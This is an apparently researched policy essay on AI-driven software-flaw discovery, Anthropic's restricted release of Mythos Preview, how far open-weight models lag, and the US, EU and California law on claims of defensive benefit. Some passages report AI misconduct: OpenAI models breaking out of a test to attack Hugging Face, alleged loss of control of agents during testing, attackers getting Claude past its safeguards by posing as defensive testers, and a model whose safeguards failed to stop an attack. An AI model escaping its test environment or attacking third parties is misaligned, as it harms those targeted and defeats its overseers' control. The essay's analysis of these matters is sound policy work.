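Rescorla examined Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0, and found no clear decline in the rate at which flaws were discovered in any of them. He also grouped flaws by the year they entered the software, from 1997 to 2000, and only the 1999 group showed a significant decline. He concluded that he could not rule out a constant rate of discovery, which would mean that finding flaws was not noticeably improving the software. The data were also too noisy to show that finding flaws had no noticeable effect.

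Part of the noise came from the database he used, which often got the age of a flaw wrong. Ozment and Schechter's *Milk or Wine* avoided this by tracing 140 flaws through the source code of OpenBSD, whose developers keep a record of every change. The study covered seven and a half years, starting in 1998. Of the flaws already present at the start, people reported 58 in the first half of that period and 28 in the second. Ozment and Schechter estimated that about two thirds of these old flaws had been found by the end. Progress was slow, since it took at least 2.6 years to find half of them. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, later extended the OpenBSD record to 22 years, added nine years of Firefox data, and found that both programs had become more secure.

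These results are evidence against Rescorla's doubts for two carefully maintained programs. But nobody recorded how hard people looked for flaws, so fewer reports could mean fewer flaws or fewer people searching.

People have since searched much more intensively. In software whose flaws they could date, Lbath and colleagues found that severe flaws at least ten years old were reported 6 to 11 times as often in July to October 2026 as in 2025. They saw no sign that such flaws were running out. The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw that Mythos Preview found was in the code for most of the period that Ozment and Schechter studied. The decline they measured was real, but it was a decline in what people could find with the methods of the time.

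### How often two people find the same flaw

Ozment measured rediscovery more directly in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*. Microsoft's security bulletins sometimes credit several people for one flaw, and Ozment asked those people whether they had worked independently. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) counted repeated discoveries in *Taking Stock* among more than 2,600 flaws, including many in Chrome and Android.

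Researchers at RAND, a US policy institute, studied how many undisclosed flaws in a private stockpile became public. CyberScoop reports results that differ widely between time periods. One of the researchers, Lillian Ablon, warned in slides for Black Hat's *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* that the chosen interval can significantly change the rate.

| Study | Flaws | Share that someone else also found |
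|---|---|---|
| Ozment | Microsoft flaws with a credited finder, 2002–2004 | 7.7% (14 of 182) while Microsoft was preparing the fix |
| RAND | A private stockpile, 2002–2016 | 0.87% after 90 days, 5.7% after a year, 40% after 14 years |
| Herr and colleagues | Several vendors' products | 12.7% overall, 10.8% for Chrome, 21.9% for Android |

The studies also looked at different populations of flaws. Many people search for flaws in Chrome and Android at the same time, partly because Google pays for reports. Herr and colleagues found that more than 60% of rediscoveries in these products came within a month of the first disclosure. RAND's stockpile may have contained flaws that were harder to find. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that the stockpile was small and possibly unusual, and that RAND measured how often flaws became public. RAND's figures would therefore not include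 a second attacker who found one of these flaws and kept it secret.

None of these rates is close to the 80% threshold in the starting example, but RAND's 40% over 14 years exceeds the 25% and 29% thresholds. So before AI search, the case for reporting a flaw was strongest for software that updates quickly and for flaws that attackers could have used for years without anyone noticing.

### Rediscovery with AI

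Ozment named the use of similar tools as an obvious cause of rediscovery, and AI has given thousands of people similar tools. Willy Tarreau, a software developer quoted by Willison (2026), said that reports to the Linux kernel's security list had risen from two or three a week to between five and ten a day in about two years. He said that cases of two people finding the same bug, which had "never happened before", now occurred daily. In May, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained of "enormous duplication due to different people finding the same things with the same tools". According to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*, the kernel's new documentation says that bugs found this way surface with several researchers at once, "often on the same day".

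Linux maintainers now ask people to treat a flaw found with AI as already public. In October, three parties reported the same flaw in the programming language PHP within six weeks. Lbath and colleagues note that attempts to exploit it began before the agreed publication date.

A higher chance of rediscovery strengthens the case for fixing flaws quickly, but not necessarily the case for a particular model. If a cheap model can find a flaw, attackers may well find it soon, but defenders can use the cheap model too, so Mythos Preview adds little. If only Mythos Preview can find the flaw, attackers probably don't have it yet. So in the earlier formula for attacks prevented, as the share that other tools would have missed rises, the share that attackers would have used tends to fall. A restricted model helps most with flaws that attackers can't find today but will be able to find before anyone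 would otherwise have fixed them.

An average rediscovery rate hides this variation. In AISLE's benchmark of 95 flaws, Simecek and colleagues found that all ten inexpensive models rediscovered the same 21 when briefed on the code, while none rediscovered 11 others.

Someone could measure how much Anthropic's early access mattered by running a newer open model on the versions of software that Mythos Preview searched in April. The flaws the open model found would be those that attackers could soon have found themselves. The test should include only flaws that were still secret when the open model was trained, and the model would have to search whole programs, because attackers don't start with the right file.

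### How long the head start lasts

When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, it hoped to give defenders time to repair software before attackers had anything similar. The most obvious way for attackers to get a similar model is through an open-weight release, which anyone can download and run privately. The developer can't withdraw such a model or monitor how people use it.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open-weight models matched the hacking ability of closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months. The newer open-weight models were also cheap. On tasks that both models always solved, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task, compared with $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5.

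UK AISI cautioned that open models might not repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made. Its July assessment of Kimi K3, conducted jointly with CAISI, seemed to justify that caution. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 32% on ExploitBench but did not run its own code in any of the 41 tasks, while the leading American models did so in 20 on average. On the simulated company network, Kimi K3 averaged 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the American models. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack, which it completed once in ten attempts.

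Z.ai released GLM 5.3 the next month, four months after the launch of Glasswing. In a comparison by Anthropic that Lbath and colleagues cite, GLM 5.3 produced complete browser-engine exploits in 12% of 410 attempts, against 14% for Mythos Preview, a difference small enough to be chance. In June, Anthropic had expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, but an open model comparable on this one skill arrived in less than three.

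Other measures give a longer lag. Across twelve security benchmarks, Lbath and colleagues put open models about 8 months behind closed ones. The first documented cases of open models finding real flaws unaided came 10 to 14 months after the first such case for any model, depending on how accurate the results had to be. But a skilled attacker wouldn't document a success, so the true delay may have been shorter. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a later open model, performed about as well as Mythos 5 on AISI's newer simulated networks.

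Vendors can write many fixes in four months, but their customers often need longer to install them. In a sample of 1,417 reports that the Zero Day Initiative passed to vendors, Lbath and colleagues found that the median time to a fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. If Anthropic reported a flaw on 7 April and the vendor took 107 days, the fix would come out in late July, shortly before GLM 5.3. Large organizations can take more than six months to install a fix on 90% of their machines, so many of those machines could remain open to attack until the end of January 2027. Work on many other fixes would start even later, because Anthropic still hadn't reported most of its candidate flaws in November.

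Browser users did better. Chrome's developers fixed flaws reported by outsiders in a median of 36 to 45 days in 2026, and the browser updates itself. Power stations and factories are much slower to install patches. IAPS cites a survey of 150 organizations with industrial equipment in which only 15% installed patches at least once a month.

The head start also assumes that attackers can't use the closed models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used Claude to attack about 30 organizations in 2025. The attackers told Claude they were doing defensive security testing, and a few of the attacks succeeded.

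### Two exploited flaws out of 442

In November, VulnCheck reported that attackers had exploited only 2 of the 442 published flaws it attributes to Anthropic, or 0.45%, and argued that the evidence did not support Anthropic's claims about danger. With only two cases, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.05% to 1.6%. Before Glasswing, attackers exploited 1.4% of the partner firms' flaws within a month of disclosure, according to Mosk's data, and that rate falls inside the interval.

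A low figure could mean that the flaws were of little use to attackers, or that people repaired the dangerous ones in time. Attackers might have used only two of the 442 flaws even if nobody had fixed any, in which case early repair prevented nothing. Or they might have used 40 if early repair had not stopped them from using 38. VulnCheck would count two exploited flaws in both cases.

Some attacks may also have gone unnoticed, and attackers have had only weeks to use the most recently published flaws. The 442 exclude most unrepaired flaws, which could pose the greatest danger.

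Decoy computers could help separate the two explanations. Security researchers already run machines that look like ordinary servers and record every attack. They could run the old, flawed versions of these programs on such machines. If attackers ignore them, the flaws are probably unattractive. If attackers keep trying to exploit them but rarely succeed against real companies, prompt updates are probably protecting people.

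Researchers could also compare similar flaws that vendors fixed at different speeds. If early repair prevents attacks, attackers should have exploited the slowly repaired flaws more often. Researchers would have to match the flaws by product and severity, because vendors tend to fix the most dangerous ones first, which would hide the benefit. They would also need far more than 442 flaws, since an 80% chance of detecting a difference between exploitation rates of 1.4% and 0.5% requires about 1,800 flaws in each group.

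A simpler check would be to have independent experts try to build exploits for a random sample of the 442 flaws. If they failed with nearly all, VulnCheck's interpretation would look much stronger. If they succeeded with many, that would show the flaws were dangerous, though attackers might still have preferred easier targets.

### Disclosures and attacks in 2026

If AI were mainly helping attackers, attacks might follow disclosure more quickly. Lbath and colleagues did find many more disclosures, counting 89,749 CVEs from January to October 2026, compared with 39,638 in the same months of 2025. The monthly total rose from 4,302 in January to 16,949 in October. The share rated high or critical also rose, from 46% in 2025 to 56% from July to October 2026.

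Only 2.4 to 2.8% of the records in each quarter name an AI system as the finder. Most records don't name any tool, so the true share is probably higher, but nobody knows how much of the increase AI caused.

The time from disclosure to attack has barely changed. Lbath and colleagues studied flaws that the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, added to its list of exploited flaws within 90 days of publication. The median delay was 2 to 5 days in every year from 2022 to 2026. CISA had evidence of an attack by the day of publication for 24 to 30% of these flaws, with no trend over time. VulnCheck also found no change in the share exploited by the day of disclosure. Public exploit code appeared a little later in 2026, after a median of 5 days, up from 1 or 2.

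Other figures look far more alarming. In April, IAPS reported that the average time from disclosure to exploitation had fallen from 2.3 years in 2018 to 23 days in 2025 and 20 hours in 2026. The security company Mandiant estimated that in 2025 the first attack came on average seven days before the patch, compared with 63 days after it in 2018 and 2019.

Part of the drop that IAPS reports may come from how the average is calculated. If it groups flaws by year of disclosure, it will fall for recent years even when attackers are no faster. Attackers have had eight years to exploit a flaw published in 2018, and a few very late attacks can raise that year's average a great deal. By April 2026, nobody could have recorded a delay of more than four months for a flaw published that year. Lbath and colleagues avoid this problem by giving every flaw the same 90 days, but they miss changes in slower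 attacks, and CISA's listing date can be later than the first attack. Mandiant's figure had already dropped to 5 days by 2023, before AI systems were finding flaws in real software, so AI can't explain most of that fall.

Lbath and colleagues conclude that defenders may have kept up with the extra flaws, or attackers may not yet be using AI on a large scale, and that one cannot tell from public records which is true. Their figures are evidence against the claim that AI has already made attackers much faster, but weak evidence about 2027, when many more attackers will have had time to learn to use models like GLM 5.3.

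### Who a restricted release leaves out

In June, Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced security tools. It was then expanding Glasswing to about 200 organizations, roughly one in a thousand of that number.

Organisations left out of the programme can still benefit from it. A small firm that uses Firefox is safer when Mozilla fixes the browser and the update installs itself. But Mozilla will not check the firm's own website or booking system, and the makers of such software had to rely on weaker models until Anthropic widened access later in the year.

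IAPS noted in April that the known partners did not include large makers of industrial control systems, such as Siemens, Rockwell and Schneider Electric. Anthropic's June expansion filled part of this gap. IAPS also expected cost to exclude independent researchers, because Mythos Preview was about five times as expensive to run as Claude Opus 4.6, and many open-source projects pay little or nothing for a report.

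Other countries can lose access suddenly. When the US government imposed its controls in June, businesses and public bodies in allied countries lost access to Anthropic's newest models without warning and, as Woodward and Rogoyski point out, had no contractual remedy. They recommend that smaller countries negotiate guaranteed access, keep open-weight models as a backup and invest in basic security, since very few could afford to train a leading model themselves.

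The best argument for restricting a model is that a few companies write software that billions of people use, and those companies can fix it. Lbath and colleagues found that in 2026 vendors and projects published 2.8 times as many flaws in their own software as the year before, while the number published by third parties, such as outside researchers, grew only by a factor of 1.6. This suggests that using AI to search for flaws has helped the owners of code most. Giving them the model first lets them search their most exposed products for flaws before attackers can do the same. Restriction is also reversible, because a developer can widen access later but can't recall a model after releasing it openly.

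Opponents of restriction argue that attackers ignore the rules while defenders wait for permission. When OpenAI's models broke out of a test in July and attacked Hugging Face, Hugging Face defended itself with open-weight models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Outsiders also find many flaws. In 2026, 70% of the credits in public records went to people or teams who had never been credited before. Lbath and colleagues found no measurements showing that identity checks and similar controls reduce misuse, so the benefit of restricting access is still an assumption.

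Both arguments depend on the date. Restriction was easy to defend between April and August 2026, when no open model was known to match Mythos Preview at writing exploits and the companies that received it had urgent work to do. Once anyone could download GLM 5.3, keeping Mythos Preview from legitimate defenders did much less to slow attackers but still hurt those defenders. The case for restriction returns with each new model that is clearly ahead, but the early months are useful only if the chosen companies have enough staff to fix the flaws it finds.

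## What the law requires of such statements

Neither the United States nor the European Union has a law specifically about claims of defensive benefit. A developer that makes a false claim of this kind may break general rules on advertising or on statements to investors. Newer laws on frontier AI mostly cover what developers tell people about catastrophic risk.

### Advertisers need evidence first

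The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the US ban on deceptive business practices. Its advertising policy requires companies to have a "reasonable basis" for an objective claim before they publish it, so a company that guesses breaks the rule even if the claim turns out to be true.

How much evidence a company needs depends on the type of claim and product, the harm a false claim could do, the cost of getting evidence, and what experts in the field would expect. The FTC says a company that writes "tests prove" must have "at least the advertised level of substantiation". For claims about safety features, the FTC's *Notice of Penalty Offenses Concerning Substantiation of Product Claims* requires reliable scientific evidence. It is unclear whether finding software flaws counts as a safety feature. A company that has received this notice and knowingly ignores it can face civil penalties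 of more than $50,000 per violation.

Companies don't need evidence for puffery, which the advertisers' trade association ANA (2024) defines as obvious hyperbole and other claims that nobody can measure. Whether a phrase is puffery or an objective claim can depend on where it appears. "A leap in cyber skills" might be puffery on a poster, but Anthropic published a similar phrase alongside test results, which makes it look much more like a measurable claim.

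### The Evolv case

The closest precedent is a physical security case, the FTC's lawsuit against Evolv Technologies. Evolv sells Express, a walk-through scanner used in schools, subways and stadiums. According to ConsumerAffairs' *FTC sues Evolv over claims about its AI-powered security system*, the company promised that Express would detect all weapons, ignore harmless items such as laptops, work more accurately than metal detectors and cut staffing costs by 70%.

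In November 2024 the FTC accused the scanner maker Evolv of making "false or unsupported claims", according to the legal blog Inside Global Tech. Its Express scanners had missed a seven-inch knife that someone then used in a school stabbing, and had raised many false alarms. Evolv had also insisted that Express was a weapons detector, not a metal detector. In its complaint, quoted by the digital rights group EFF, the FTC called this "solely a marketing distinction", because the scanners detected only metal.

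Evolv settled the case, which the FTC's commissioners approved 5–0. According to the FTC, the order bans the company from misrepresenting how well its products detect weapons, how often they raise false alarms and how they compare with metal detectors. It also bans misrepresentations about labour costs, test results and the use of AI. Evolv paid no fine, but some schools could cancel contracts they had signed between April 2022 and June 2023.

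A buyer of an AI bug-finder needs nearly the same measurements: missed flaws, false alarms, cost, and a comparison with older tools. A developer that advertised its model as more accurate and cheaper than fuzzing, without comparing the two, would be in much the same position as Evolv.

The Evolv case has limits as a precedent. Evolv settled, so no court decided how much evidence would have been enough. Its failures were also easier to detect, since anyone can test a scanner by carrying a knife through it, while a flaw that a model misses may stay hidden for years. The FTC acted more than two years after some of the schools had signed their contracts. A similar delay could outlast the AI model in question, since Anthropic replaced Mythos Preview with Mythos 5 in two months.

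Only the government can enforce the FTC Act, but competitors can sue over false advertising under another federal law, the Lanham Act. AISLE and Anthropic, for example, could in principle sue each other. The competitor generally has to prove that the claim is false, whereas the FTC can win by showing that the advertiser lacked evidence. Proving a claim false may be very hard without access to the model.

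### What a stock market listing changes

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has brought cases against several companies and a founder for exaggerating their AI to investors or clients. In March 2024 it fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000. Delphia had advertised that it used AI and its clients' data to pick investments, but it didn't have that capability. In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto Automation had misled investors about a system for taking drive-through orders, most of which still needed human help. That April it charged the founder of the shopping app Nate with raising more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases. According to the SEC, workers overseas were completing them by hand.

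Investigators could check each of these claims by finding out who or what did the work. None of the cases depended on how much good a working AI product had done, which is the harder question about Mythos Preview.

Anthropic now has far more to lose from a misstatement. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the company raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public in November. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought those shares can sue over a materially false statement in the S-1 without proving that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone. If the truth came out and pushed the shares 10% below their offering price, the loss on the whole offering would be about $8 billion.

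Blog posts and dashboards are not part of the S-1 unless the company includes them. Investors can still sue over them under the SEC's Rule 10b-5, but they have to prove that the company knew a statement was false or was reckless about it. The rule also applied to Anthropic before the listing, but an investor in a private company normally has to show that they relied on the false statement. For widely traded shares, courts presume that the price reflected the statement, so thousands of shareholders can sue together.

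Forecasts get more protection. Investors usually can't win a private suit over a listed company's forecast if the company gave meaningful warnings with it, or if they can't prove the company knew the forecast was false. Congress excluded initial public offerings from this protection, so Anthropic took a greater legal risk with any forecast in its S-1 than it would by publishing the same forecast on its blog today.

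### California's ban on misleading statements about risk

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, regulates statements about AI risk directly. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* quotes the law as barring developers of frontier models from making "any materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from their models or about how they manage it. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks. The law exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so an honest but careless mistake may still violate it.

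As worded, the ban applies to exaggerating a catastrophic risk as well as hiding one. A developer that invented such a risk to sell its model could therefore break the law. But the definition of catastrophic risk is narrow. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in damage. For cyberattacks, the model must also be acting without meaningful human oversight. The ban probably doesn't cover a warning that criminals will use a model to steal passwords. Tech Policy Press published a piece criticizing the threshold as too high for employees who want to report a danger.

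The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is small for a large company. At its April revenue rate, Anthropic took in that much about every 18 minutes. Legislators lowered the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exception while revising the bill, according to a California Assembly analysis.

Another weakness, according to ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), is that the law has no mechanism for verifying that companies keep their commitments. Employees can fill part of this gap. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that they can report a large developer to the authorities for materially false statements about its framework.

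Some people worried that punishing false statements would make developers say less about risk. In comments on the article about SB 53, its author agreed that this would be a problem if companies could stay silent, but thought the ban was worthwhile because the law probably requires them to publish fairly detailed information. Companies can redact some of it, for instance to protect trade secrets or cybersecurity.

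An early complaint came in February, when the watchdog group the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without following its own safety commitments (Fortune, 2026). Since SB 53 took effect in January, the state can fine a developer that ignores its own framework, which previously might only have hurt the developer's reputation.

### The lawsuits against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the break-in at Hugging Face and similar incidents. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The unfair competition law covers statements likely to deceive people, even if the company didn't intend to deceive them. It sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial damage.

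The complaint alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments, when it knew that its safeguards were inadequate. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. These allegations are unproven. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

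Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June for marketing ChatGPT as safe, according to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). In September the state asked for a temporary injunction, which Digital Policy Alert (2026) lists as still under consideration.

Both states accuse OpenAI of making its products or tests sound safer than they were. If they win, developers will have to be more careful with reassurances such as "our safeguards are robust". The cases will probably clarify less about how much evidence a developer needs before promising to help defenders.

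### What is in force in December 2026

| Law | Status | Main relevance |
|---|---|---|
| FTC Act | In force | Objective claims that promote a product |
| US securities laws | In force | Statements that matter to investors |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Catastrophic risk and how developers manage it |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | In force since August 2025, with fines since August 2026 | Systemic risk and information given to regulators |
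| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Safety frameworks and incident reports |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Annual independent audits from 2028 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed in September 2026 | Standards for AI auditors, with a registry due by 2029 |

New York will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Fines for failing to report or for making false statements will reach $1 million for a first violation.

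Breaking the EU's rules can cost much more. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine a provider that gives it incorrect or misleading information in response to a formal request up to 3% of the provider's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $30 billion, that is up to $900 million. But this penalty applies to answers to the regulator, so it doesn't cover exaggerated promises in product announcements.

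Illinois will make audits mandatory, but like the voluntary ones, they could leave claims of benefit unchecked. Audits under California's new laws could do the same. The laws define an audit as an assessment of the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Since no state law requires a model to help defenders, an auditor wouldn't have to measure whether it does.

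In November, experts advising California's governor recommended mandatory safety standards, independent testing throughout a model's development and the power to order an emergency shutdown. These recommendations, described in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), are not yet law. Congress has not passed a general law on frontier AI either.

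### Two sentences under these rules

The claim that a model "found thousands of severe flaws" is objective, so the FTC could ask what evidence the developer had on the day it published the claim. In April, Anthropic had the model's own ratings and a small sample in which human reviewers had largely agreed with them. If buyers understood "found" to mean that people had confirmed thousands of flaws, this evidence was not enough, and later confirmations would not make up for the lack of evidence at publication.

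Anthropic could also argue that it wasn't advertising, because it had declined to sell the model to the public. That argument would be weaker for a launch partner expected to pay once its credits ran out, and weaker still for the models Anthropic put on general sale in June. SB 53 would probably not apply, because a count of flaws is not a statement about catastrophic risk.

A promise that a model "will give defenders a lasting advantage" is legally much safer for the developer, because it has no date or measure and a court might dismiss it as puffery. Anthropic's wording was more cautious still, since it called Glasswing a step toward such an advantage. A testable version, with a deadline and a number, would give buyers more useful information, but it would also give plaintiffs a better case, so the law gives developers a reason to stay vague.

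Even a vague forecast can mislead people about present facts. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that an honest opinion in a share prospectus can be unlawful if the company leaves out facts that undermine the basis investors would expect the opinion to have. If a developer promised defenders a lasting advantage while its own data showed that customers with the model suffered as many break-ins as those without it, investors might have a case, but they would need to learn about the data. Now that Anthropic is listed, federal law protects its employees who report suspected securities fraud, including fraud about a model's benefits.

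Selective emphasis is harder to punish. If Anthropic advertised that wolfSSL confirmed 97% of its reports as real problems, and let buyers think all of those were exploitable flaws, the advertisement could be deceptive even though the figure was accurate. A developer that published no figures would usually avoid liability. In *Macquarie* (2024), the Supreme Court held that pure silence does not violate Rule 10b-5(b), although leaving out a fact can be unlawful if it makes another statement misleading.

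OpenAI's August statement that more organizations can now fix serious vulnerabilities "faster" may be legally riskier than either of the two sentences. The statement is in the present tense, and "faster" implies a comparison, so the FTC could ask OpenAI for the repair times it measured before publishing the claim.
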